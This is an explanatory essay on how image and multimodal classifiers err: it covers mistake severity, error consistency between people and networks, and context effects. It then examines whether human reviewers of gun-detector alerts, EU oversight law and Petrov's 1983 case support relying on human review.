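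Average severity can also mislead, because adding mild errors lowers it. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors of severity 10 and ten of severity 2, for an average of 6. If a new version makes the same errors plus twenty more of severity 2, the average drops to 4, although nothing has improved. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that two methods that used the category tree in training lowered the average largely by adding mild errors, while the number of severe errors stayed about the same when the tree had a strong influence. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* also notes that the average alone gives an incomplete picture, and reports the number of errors at each level.

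Newer work applies the idea to multimodal models, which answer in words and don't have to choose from a fixed list. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, asked 18 models to identify organisms at every level from phylum to species. They score a wrong answer by how much of its place in the tree of life it shares with the right one:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of the lowest shared group}}{\text{depth of the answer} + \text{depth of the truth}}$$

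The root of the tree has depth 0, kingdoms have depth 1, and so on down to orders at depth 4 and families at depth 5. If the correct label is a warbler family and the model answers with the thrush family, the two share an order, so the similarity is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. If the model answers "fungi", the two labels share only the root and the similarity is 0, though a plain count of errors would treat both answers the same.

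The 18 models gave the right phylum 72% of the time and the right scientific name 12% of the time. Getting the phylum wrong can mean mistaking an insect for a snail. But the models had to generate the names themselves, so some of these errors may come from gaps in their vocabulary. All were fairly small models with downloadable weights, and larger ones may do better.

The leading multimodal models now make few gross errors on ordinary scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine systems from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them film scenes with complicated human behaviour. An early version of Gemini mistook a wall lamp for a second gun. The more recent systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost no recognition errors.

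That is real progress, but 200 images are too few to measure the low error rates that matter for rare events. A system that misclassifies one image in 1,000 has about an 80% chance of making no errors on a test of that size, yet the same rate produced about 1,000 false alarms in the example of the million video clips. This test also can't show whether the remaining errors are near or distant ones.

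### Whether machines and people err on the same images

Two observers can make equally many errors on entirely different images. This matters for human review, because a reviewer who finds the same images hard as the machine does will catch fewer of its mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap and called it error consistency. They used a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

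$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p and q, c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A kappa of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same images.

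Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 images right and a network gets 80. By chance, they should both be right on 72 images and both wrong on 2, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.74. If they are both right on 75 and both wrong on 5, the observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.80, and kappa is 0.06 / 0.26, or 0.23. Kappa cannot reach 1 here because the network makes more errors than the person. Even if the network failed on all ten images the person got wrong, kappa would be only 0.62.

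In 2020, the overlap between people's errors and networks' errors was slight. On the pictures with conflicting cues, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.33 between two people but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. A network designed to imitate the brain's visual system matched people's errors no better. But its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71, so two networks with very different designs failed on largely the same images.

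Later figures are higher, but they come from different sets of images and can't be read as a single trend. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and models answered questions about images, the best models reached about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the rest. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) raised one network's kappa from 0.28 to 0.37 just by blurring the images it received. Blurring removes fine detail that people also miss when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second, as in that test. Some of the difference between people and machines may therefore come from how much fine detail each takes in.

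Higher accuracy does not reliably bring more human-like errors, but the two can go together. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already classified. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 made errors that overlapped with people's errors as much as people's errors overlapped with each other's. Overlap for the other 30 was typically about 78% of the human level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overlap.

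Kappa depends only on whether each answer was right. If a person takes a blurred clarinet for a flute and a network takes it for a rifle, this counts as agreement because both are wrong. A high kappa is therefore compatible with absurd errors. Human review can benefit from a low kappa, because a reviewer who finds different images hard from those the network does is in a better position to correct it.

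### Mistakes, or patterns that people don't use

A network that relies on features people ignore may have made a mistake, or it may have found something real. The question arose over adversarial examples, which are images altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, argues that such features are real. The philosopher Cameron Buckner took up the question in 2020. It applies equally to the textures and local shapes in unaltered photographs.

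The patterns can be called real because they lead to correct predictions on new images. The network that could take in only small patches correctly classified photographs it had never seen, which would be impossible if the patches contained only noise. A network that lost much of its ability to use fine detail did far worse at identifying dog breeds, so the detail carried information about the breed.

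One objection is that a pattern may hold in one collection of images and nowhere else. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network trained on ordinary photographs on the repainted versions, and the right label was among its top five guesses only 16% of the time. A network trained on the repainted images scored 83% on ordinary photographs. Shape still predicted the label when the style of the images changed, but texture mostly did not, which on this view is the problem with relying on texture.

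But shape can mislead too. An object must be able to fire to be a gun, and a good replica has the right shape but can't fire. People fooled by replicas are also relying on a feature that usually predicts the right answer but isn't what makes it right. On this view, people's cues differ from a network's in how widely they work, but both stand in for facts that the image does not contain.

A third possibility is that some of these features are by-products of how networks process images, with no counterpart in the world. Geirhos and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this, in which each network has its own quirks. Two networks with different structures, one with 121 layers and the other with 18, had a kappa of 0.79 on line drawings. But both had learned from ImageNet and belonged to the same broad family of designs, so this comparison cannot show whether the features they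 shared came from the photographs or from how that family processes them.

Whether the pattern in the foil was real matters to engineers, but not to someone facing an armed police response. The alert was wrong either way, because the school wanted to detect guns, and a feature that predicts the label "gun" in training images is only a proxy for one. If a pattern holds only in the training images, different training can weaken the network's reliance on it with little loss of accuracy, as training on repainted photographs did for texture. If the pattern also holds where the classifier will work, removing that reliance may prevent some absurd errors but cause a larger number of ordinary ones.

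## Context: the surroundings and purpose of what is classified

An object's surroundings are another pattern that usually helps a classifier but sometimes misleads it. A grey shape beside a kitchen sink is probably a kettle, while the same shape on a lawn is more likely a stone. The surroundings and other objects in view are called scene context, and a classifier can use them because they are part of the image. Situational context consists of facts about purpose, people and events, such as whether a gun is a stage prop or whom an insulting comment addresses. The input may not contain these facts.

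### Surroundings can help or distract

A well-known example of misleading surroundings is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. Its top label for the cow in a pasture was "cow", with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. The labels for another seaside photograph included "mammal" but not "cow".

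To measure how much the background affects a classifier, Beery and her co-authors used pictures from wildlife cameras, which stay in one place, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from nine other sites, although the overall mix of animals was similar. When the pictures were cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The background therefore seems to have caused some of the errors, but even with cropping, the error rate more than doubled at new sites. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because lighting and camera type also vary between sites, and cropping enlarges the animal as well as removing its surroundings.

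Newer networks also use the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig removed the main object from 1,137 photographs and had software fill the hole. Six networks still named the missing object's category in 13% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for a random choice among 1,000 categories. Some of these correct answers could come from traces of the object that the software left behind. When the object was kept but the background was replaced with a plain or noisy one, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points.

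They then pasted objects into backgrounds that suited them less and less. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the best and worst matches, and it fell in all 35 networks they tested. But they judged the matches using image classifiers, counting two categories as close if the classifiers represented them similarly. When they used a tree of word meanings instead, the accuracy curve had a different shape. So an object that looks very out of place to a person isn't necessarily hard for a network to classify. With some backgrounds, accuracy rose as the match got worse. This happened more often with human environments than with nature scenes, perhaps because human environments vary more and create weaker expectations.

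Some networks also misclassify an image after detecting the right object in it. A vision transformer, a common type of network, divides an image into patches and combines information from them to classify it. In some of the failures, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. Using the patches to revise the answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although Bersch and colleagues measured this gain on the same images they had used to study the problem.

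Whether the background helps also depends on the model. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) asked two multimodal models to pick an object's name from eight options. InternVL was right 76% of the time when it saw the object on a grey background and 91% when it saw the whole scene. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%, even though the test favoured models that use the background. Each wrong option was typical of a different kind of scene, so a model that recognised a kitchen could rule out most of them without looking at the object.

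Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, studied when surroundings help and when they distract. They edited photographs to replace one object with another, such as a laptop on an office desk with a large piece of ham, and asked six multimodal models to name the object in that spot. The models named about 80% of the original objects and about 40% of the replacements that did not suit the scene. The editing doesn't explain the drop, because the models had no trouble naming a laptop that replaced another laptop. But they also named only about 50% of the replacements that did suit the scene, so most of the drop came from something other than poor fit, perhaps because the new objects were less common.

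The clearer evidence comes from adding visual noise, like the grain in a bad photograph. Adding noise to the surroundings made the models better at naming objects that did not belong there, and the improvement grew with the amount of noise. When moderate noise covered the object instead, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the out-of-place objects that replaced them. They apparently named whatever would normally be found in that spot. Security cameras often record people who are far away or badly lit, so one would expect the surroundings to influence the answer most in their footage.

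### Asking about the unexpected object

Unlike COOCo, which changes the image, *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the image and changes the question. The researchers took 50 yes-or-no questions from an existing test and replaced the object in each. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced the question of whether it contained a baseball bat, which it did, with one about a vehicle, which was also there but has little to do with baseball. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep. Neither was in the picture, but a sheep would have fitted in well.

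They report the results as F1, a score that combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that a system finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A program that finds every gun by raising an alert on every image has perfect recall, but its F1 is close to zero if guns are rare. For yes-or-no questions, Li and his co-authors calculate F1 once for "yes" and once for "no", average the two and multiply by 100. The two answers are equally common here, so random guessing scores about 50.

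GPT-5, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 100 on the original questions and 61 on the new ones. Three smaller models fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58. With only 50 questions, a model that gets 30 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 74%, so GPT-5 may have been guessing or doing much better than guessing. Visual difficulty could also have contributed to the drop. Li and colleagues rule it out because the images are identical, but the vehicle may have been smaller or further away than the bat.

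Their full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, and GPT-5 scored 78.6 on it. To find surprising objects for half of the questions, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger things in each photograph, without the photograph, and asked whether a certain smaller object was likely to be there too. They kept the objects that GPT-5 had called unlikely but that were in the photograph. For the other half, a program chose absent objects that seemed to suit the scene. Because it comes from forty times as many questions, 78.6 is a much better estimate than 61 of how GPT-5 handles unexpected objects.

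GPT-5 found 71% of the objects that were present, and 84% of its "yes" answers were right, so its F1 for "yes" was 0.77. It also answered "yes" for about 13% of absent objects. Small objects are harder to see, but size doesn't explain all of the misses, because GPT-5 found fewer objects here than in the older test among both large objects (84% versus 94%) and small ones (68% versus 78%).

Detectors can also report objects that aren't in the image. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, which searches an image for anything the user names, found 92% of the objects that were present but reported 45% of the absent ones. OWLv2, another such detector, found only 63% but reported 19% of the absent ones. The choice of threshold probably explains part of this difference. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) found that multimodal models did well on absent objects chosen at random but worse on absent objects that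 usually accompany the things in the picture.

### Objects in unusual company

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested whether the problem persists across modern image networks, using a measure of how often two objects appear together. It is called normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. If p(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b, then

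$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

The top line compares how often the objects appear together with how often they would by chance. The bottom line scales the result to between −1, for objects that never appear together, and 1, for objects that always do. Zero means they appear together as often as chance would predict.

In an invented example, 200 of 100,000 photographs contain a toaster, 1,500 contain a microwave and 50 contain both. By chance, the two would appear together in 3 photographs, so they appear together about 17 times as often as expected. The numerator is log 16.7 = 2.81, the denominator is −log 0.0005 = 7.60, and the NPMI is 0.37. If 10,000 photographs contain a car, 20 would contain both a car and a toaster by chance. If only 5 do, the NPMI of toaster and car is −0.14.

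They calculated these values for 80 kinds of object in a large collection of everyday photographs. They then compared networks' accuracy on photographs showing each kind of object with its most typical companions and with its least typical ones. They tested five families of networks: detectors with a fixed list of categories, detectors that take object names in words, networks trained on images without labels, networks trained to match images with captions, and multimodal models. All five did worse with unusual companions, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The accuracy measures differed between families, so these gaps can't be used to rank them.

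The test had only 389 photographs of objects in unusual surroundings, since such photographs are rare by definition, and 28 of the 64 kinds of object had fewer than three each. The result also depends somewhat on the definition of "unusual". When the researchers took the NPMI values from another collection of photographs, the gaps in the networks they rechecked shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared.

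To get more images, the researchers generated 5,523 artificial scenes, called STRANGE-Bench. One network they tested was based on DINOv3, a model that Meta trained without labels, and they had trained it further to name everyday objects. When objects appeared in typical combinations, its F1 stayed near 90, whether an object was alone or had four others around it. In unusual combinations, its F1 fell from 92 to 48 as the number of surrounding objects rose. To check whether the objects were simply badly drawn, the researchers asked people to list what they saw in an early version of the scenes. People named 98% of the main objects when they stood alone and 97% when they stood among things that never appeared with them in the training photographs. The network found 98% and 67%, so the objects were recognisable and the problem lay in the network. The detectors did far better. Grounding DINO's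 accuracy measure was 93.3 for typical combinations and 90.9 for unusual ones.

More training data did not narrow the gap on the artificial scenes, which was 10.8 points for a network trained on 400 million captioned images and 14.7 points for a similar network trained on 2 billion. Larger networks trained on the same data had smaller gaps but did not eliminate them.

The researchers also tried a remedy, which changes the company that objects keep during training. The software pastes cut-out objects into the training photographs and favours objects that rarely appear with the largest thing in the picture. The chance of pasting object b into a photograph whose largest object is a is proportional to

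$$e^{\,3.5 \times (1-\text{NPMI}(a,b))/2}$$

With the invented numbers above, the classifier would be 11 times as likely to label a photograph of a toaster "giraffe" as "microwave", even though giraffes never appear with toasters.

For the DINOv3 network, the average gap fell from 22 points to about zero on the artificial scenes, but only from 5.5 to 3.9 on real photographs. Pasting objects without favouring unusual pairs produced most of this improvement, bringing the two gaps to about zero and 4.1. For a detector with a fixed list of categories, the gap on real photographs fell from 9.2 to 8.5. The remedy takes few resources and did not reduce overall accuracy, but it leaves most of the gap on real photographs. Deleting the companions from the training images worked even less well, slightly widening that gap, perhaps because a network that often sees an object alone learns nothing about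 unusual combinations. Gairola and colleagues did not try the remedy on multimodal models, which learn which objects to associate from enormous collections of web images.

This kind of reliance on context could cause a gun detector to miss guns or flag harmless objects. If most of its training images of guns come from shooting ranges and films, it may miss a gun in a school corridor because those images rarely show guns in such a setting. If its makers correct this by adding many images of guns in corridors but few of other things that students carry, the detector comes to treat the corridor as a sign of a gun, and it may rate a snack bag in a student's hand as more likely to be a gun than it should.

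### Why ordinary scenes look nearly solved

Murlidaran and Eckstein, by contrast, found that recent multimodal models had almost eliminated recognition errors on 200 images. Memorization is unlikely to explain this, since the models also described 100 unpublished images about as well as people did.

Both results can be right, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked each model to say in one sentence what was happening and to leave out objects that did not help to explain it. They then looked mainly for errors about objects that people had mentioned in their own best description. A model that overlooked a vehicle behind a baseball game would not be marked down for it, although the same oversight would produce a wrong answer in the ORIC test. The images also differ, since nobody had chosen Murlidaran and Eckstein's 200 for objects in odd places.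 In ordinary scenes the surroundings usually point to the right answer, so a model that relies on them does well.

One type of error persisted in the newer models. Murlidaran and Eckstein covered a third of each image at a time to see which parts a description depended on, and found that the models' descriptions sometimes depended on different parts than people's did. This seldom made the descriptions much worse, but it fits with the evidence that models and people can reach the same answer from different cues. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that the models match people on all visual tasks.

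*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on images that deliberately break expectations, such as a black banana or a boat in a bathroom. People answered 96% of the questions correctly and the best commercial model about 60%. Some of the questions concern colour, number or position, so the gap does not measure scene context alone.

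The newest models that Murlidaran and Eckstein tested date from late 2025, as does the research on GPT-5. Companies have since released stronger models that may handle unexpected objects much better, so it would be wrong to treat a score of 78.6 as a limit on what multimodal models can do.

A school's gun detector is probably not a large multimodal model, so better multimodal models would not automatically improve it. One picture per second from each of the 7,000 cameras in Baltimore County would come to about 600 million images a day, which would be very expensive to process with a large multimodal model. A small specialised detector is a more plausible first stage, perhaps with a larger model to check its alerts. If so, the results for detectors are a better guide to what the cameras will miss or wrongly flag, and the results for multimodal models apply mainly to checking the alerts. Like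 a human reviewer, the larger model could remove false alarms but could not recover guns that the detector missed.

### Identical content, different meaning

A comment consisting of a single slur is a quotation if it answers the question "What did he shout at you?" and an attack if it appears under a stranger's photograph. A classifier that reads only the comment receives the same input in both cases. Likewise, a photograph of an actor with a realistic prop gun can look the same as one of someone with a working gun, and a picture that a father takes of his child to show a doctor may contain nothing that distinguishes it from an abusive one.

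Better perception can't settle cases in which identical inputs have different right answers. A classifier calculates its score from the input, so it gives identical inputs the same score, and at least one of its answers must be wrong. Some multimodal models vary their answers at random, but this doesn't help because the variation is unrelated to which answer is right.

Suppose 100 identical pictures reach a gun detector, and 99 show a prop while one shows a real gun. The detector can raise no alert and miss the real gun, or raise 100 alerts, 99 of them false. At best, it can give each picture a score of 0.01 for "real gun", which is accurate but doesn't identify the picture that shows the real gun. In general, if a share p of identical inputs belongs to one category and the rest to another, no classifier can have an error rate on them below the smaller of p and 1 − p. More training, a larger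 network or closer analysis of detail can't lower this limit.

The argument is valid, but how much it matters depends on how often inputs are indistinguishable. A sharper camera might show a plastic seam on the prop, so the pictures would no longer be identical. Most comments that quote a slur also contain other clues, such as quotation marks or the words "he called me", that a better language model can use. Many errors that seem to come from missing situational context are therefore failures to use information already in the input. The Tesla that reacted to a truck carrying traffic lights is another example, because the truck was in view and a better system could have taken it into account.

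Whether a classification is an error also depends on how people define the category. A program that looks for gun-shaped objects is right to flag both the prop and the weapon, and one that looks for a forbidden word is right to flag both comments. Errors can arise when a school wants to detect danger, or a website wants to prohibit attacks, but uses the shape or the word as a substitute, because whether something is dangerous or an attack depends partly on facts outside the picture or the comment.

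*MMOOC* (2026) offers a test that includes questions nobody could answer from the image, even with general knowledge about the world, for instance because background information is missing. It treats a refusal to answer these questions as correct. That standard is sensible for a chatbot but less useful for a school, where somebody still has to decide whether to call the police.

This limit no longer applies when the system receives extra information that makes the two inputs differ. A website can supply the whole conversation along with the comment, and a school can supply its rehearsal calendar, a list of registered props or the view from another camera. The limit applies to a particular input, not to machines in general. Some systems read only isolated comments or single frames because people designed them that way.

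But a system can use the missing fact only if someone has recorded it. A calendar can show that a rehearsal starts at three o'clock, but not that the object in a student's hand is the prop, and often nobody has written down what a person intends. The information can also be false, or somebody may exploit it, because a system that ignores guns during rehearsals will also ignore a real one.

The system also has to weigh the extra information properly. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) describes a test of this that gives a model an image and a text that contradicts it. The image might show ice cream in a microwave while the text mentions leftovers, and the instructions tell the model to rely on the image if the two conflict. A model that follows the text anyway could dismiss a visible gun because a calendar entry mentions a play. The noise experiments by Merlo and colleagues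 give another reason for caution, since their models named out-of-place objects better when less of the scene was visible.

A human reviewer who has only the detector's picture to go on can't tell a perfect replica from a gun either, but a school secretary who knows that the drama club is rehearsing, or who can phone the teacher in the room, may be able to.

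## The argument for a human reviewer

Anyone who sees a clear picture of a snack bag can tell that it isn't a gun, without knowing anything about neural networks. The argument for human review starts from this fact and has five premises:

1. The machine makes errors that a person would see at once.
2. The reviewer receives enough information to see them.
3. The reviewer goes on looking carefully.
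4. The reviewer is willing to overrule the machine.
5. The overruling takes effect.

Therefore, review removes these errors.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it covers only errors that a person would see at once, not near errors such as mistaking a good replica for a real gun.

Good evidence already supports the first premise. For example, people easily named objects shown in unusual combinations, but a network often missed them. The rest of the argument concerns the reviewer's working conditions, and research on classifiers alone can't establish it.

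Premises 2 to 5 must also all hold for the same error. A careful reviewer can't reject a false alarm if the picture is too small, and rejecting it achieves nothing if the police are already on their way. Suppose each of these four premises holds for 90% of the errors that satisfy the ones before it. Review then removes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the errors and lets about a third through.

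### How many errors get through

The rate of errors that remain after review is the machine's error rate times the chance that the reviewer accepts an output given that it is wrong:

$$P(\text{error gets through}) = P(\text{machine wrong}) \times P(\text{reviewer accepts} \mid \text{machine wrong})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If a reviewer rejects an output but it takes effect anyway, it counts here as accepted.

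Suppose a classifier decides whether each of 100,000 images shows a gun, and it is wrong on 2% of them, or 2,000. A reviewer, who is wrong on 5% of images when judging them alone, checks every answer. If the two sets of errors are independent, the reviewer is also wrong on 5% of the 2,000 images the classifier got wrong, so 100 of those errors remain, or 0.1% of all images.

Now suppose the reviewer sees the machine's answer first and goes along with it 40% of the time without really checking, but otherwise judges as before. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43, so 860 errors get through. That is more than eight times as many as before, although the machine and the reviewer's eyesight haven't changed.

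Better eyesight would hardly help this reviewer, since halving the 5% error rate would still leave 830 errors, compared with 480 if the 40% figure were halved. The reviewer's overall accuracy would also be a poor measure of how well they catch errors, because someone who approves everything is right on 98% of these images.

A reviewer's errors may not be independent of the machine's even if the machine doesn't sway the reviewer, because some images are hard for both. In the earlier example with a kappa of 0.23, the person was wrong on 10% of all images but on 25% of those that the network got wrong. Reviewers should catch absurd errors more easily, since these involve images that people find easy. But in the experiments on overlapping errors, people classified images without first seeing a machine's answer, so a low overlap isn't evidence that a reviewer who does see the answer will resist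 it.

### Stanislav Petrov

The strongest case for human review comes from the Cold War. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a Soviet command centre that received data from early-warning satellites, which detected the heat of missile engines. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and the accepted explanation is that sunlight on high clouds had registered as launches.

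The system sorted signals into launches and everything else, though it was not a neural network, and it confused two unrelated things. A person reviewing its output rejected the error when accepting it could have contributed to a nuclear war.

But Petrov did not see the error at once, which the argument assumes a reviewer will do. He had no picture in which the "missile" was plainly a cloud. According to his later interviews, he reasoned his way to the answer. He expected a real American attack to involve a huge number of missiles, so five made no sense. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed no missiles either, but this was weak evidence at first because radar could pick them up only later in their flight.

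Petrov therefore understood the situation and the machine's weaknesses, and he had a second source of information. He also had minutes to think about one extraordinary alarm, and superiors who would listen to his judgment. Someone checking a gun detector's alerts may have only a picture and a few seconds, and may already have dismissed dozens of false alarms that day. ZeroEyes, a company that sells gun detection with human verification, says it can verify a detection and send an alert in as little as three to five seconds.

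Petrov's willingness to overrule the machine was also partly personal. He later said that he had been far from certain, and he thought a colleague on the same shift might well have reported an attack. If so, a different reviewer under the same arrangement would have passed the error on.

The case has other limits as evidence. Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov. He could not launch anything himself, and the people above him might have rejected the alarm too, so we can't tell how close the error came to causing a war. His main reason for doubt would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. The case shows that a reviewer can catch an error of this kind, but we can't estimate from one success how often reviewers do.

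### Who relies on the argument

Companies that sell gun detectors make the argument openly. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation*, a page about its product for schools and other customers, begins: "Computers make mistakes. But not the same mistakes a human makes." This is the assumption of independent errors in everyday language. The page then says that a person always verifies a gun detection. It also quotes a line, which it attributes to IBM in 1979, saying that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Accountability is a separate reason for having a human reviewer, and it would apply even if the reviewer caught no errors.

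ZeroEyes makes a stronger claim on one version of its web page, which says that human verification "ensures zero false positives". Another version says only that it "minimizes false positives". The first claim would be true only if reviewers never accepted a false alarm.

ZeroEyes says it puts detecting weapons ahead of reducing false alarms because its analysts filter the false alarms out. This is reasonable if missing a gun is much worse than having an analyst check a harmless image. But it means that the machine's error rate in the formula is not fixed, because relying on reviewers can lead a company to accept a higher one. If a lower threshold triples the number of false alarms and reviewers accept the same share of them, three times as many get through, and the increase could be larger if the extra alerts make reviewers less careful. ZeroEyes reports more than 1,000 verified alerts about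 real weapons at its customers' sites, but that figure doesn't measure how many false alarms its analysts passed on or how many guns the system missed.

School districts rely on this argument when they choose a product. In SecurityInformed's *ZeroEyes*, a trade site's page about the company, one district's security director says that a neighbouring district got so many false alarms from a different system that its staff began ignoring them. The director calls the human in the loop "very important to us". The story is second-hand, and it supports both sides, because the neighbouring district's staff could also have checked the alerts but stopped paying attention to them.

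Officials can also use the argument to defend a system after a mistake. After the Doritos alert in Baltimore County, the school system and the company both said that the technology had worked as intended, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. That makes sense if the software only has to flag possible guns and people have to reject the false alarms. The alerts went to principals and safety assistants in the school and to security staff at the district's central office. The agreed remedy was aimed at these reviewers rather than the software. In Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, the councilman says that they all agreed on annual retraining so that staff follow the existing protocols.

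Under the World Health Organization's principles, final decisions in medicine should remain with humans. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) endorses this for software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose a blood cancer. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, both in the White House's policy framework and in new state legislation.

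### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. A human reviewer can therefore take part before the decision is made, which can keep it from being solely automated, or reconsider an automated decision afterwards.

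The word "solely" in Article 22 is a weak point, because an organisation might try to escape the rule by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an employee can have both and still approve nearly everything, and Article 22 contains no test of how many wrong outputs the employee rejects.

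Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the five premises. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category covering certain uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, along with some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to deliver the system in a form that lets human overseers understand its limitations, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties address what the reviewer can see and whether the reviewer's decision to overrule the system can take effect.

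The article requires less on reviewers' willingness to overrule the machine. It says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence, but a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. In the worked example, a reviewer who knew about the bias but still went along with 40% of the machine's answers would let through the same 860 errors.

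The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The formula shows why "separately" matters. If 2,000 matches are wrong and each reviewer independently accepts 5% of them, both reviewers accept only 5. If each accepts 43%, as in the example of the swayed reviewer, but their errors are unrelated, both accept about 370. If the same thing sways both of them every time, such as a high score on the screen, they accept the same 860 and the second reviewer catches no additional errors.

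European or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to certain regulated products. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

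Some systems will have longer to comply. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under a grace period, as long as the design does not change significantly. A detector on the market before December 2027 could therefore remain in use for some time without meeting the human oversight requirements.

### Ben Green's objection

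Even a law in full force would help only if reviewers can do what it requires. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that the evidence suggests people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of oversight gives governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

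Green proposes shifting the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

One reply is that absurd errors are easier to catch than the errors of many government algorithms. A reviewer can see from a picture of a snack bag that there is no gun, but nothing in a court file shows whether a program is right to predict that the defendant will commit another crime. This difference is a good reason not to apply findings about predictions directly to gun detectors. But an obvious error is only easier to recognise, and a reviewer who has stopped looking, or who is afraid to overrule the machine, will let it through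 as easily as a subtle one.

Defenders of review can also say that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. In Baltimore County, monitors filtered out 96% of the objects that Omnilert's software flagged, so schools would have received about 25 times as many alerts without review. It would be hard to argue that they would have been better off. We can't tell from this figure whether the monitors also rejected any real guns.

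Whether this answers Green depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. Suppose an agency would accept a program without review only if it made no more than one error in 1,000 cases. Because a person will check the output, the agency buys a program that makes 20 errors in 1,000. With the swayed reviewer from the earlier example, 8.6 of those errors get through. Review has removed more than half of the program's errors, yet the public faces over eight times as many as it would have if the agency had bought a program it would accept without review. The numbers are invented, but ZeroEyes' stated preference for detection over fewer false alarms shows that a company can tolerate more machine errors because people check the output.

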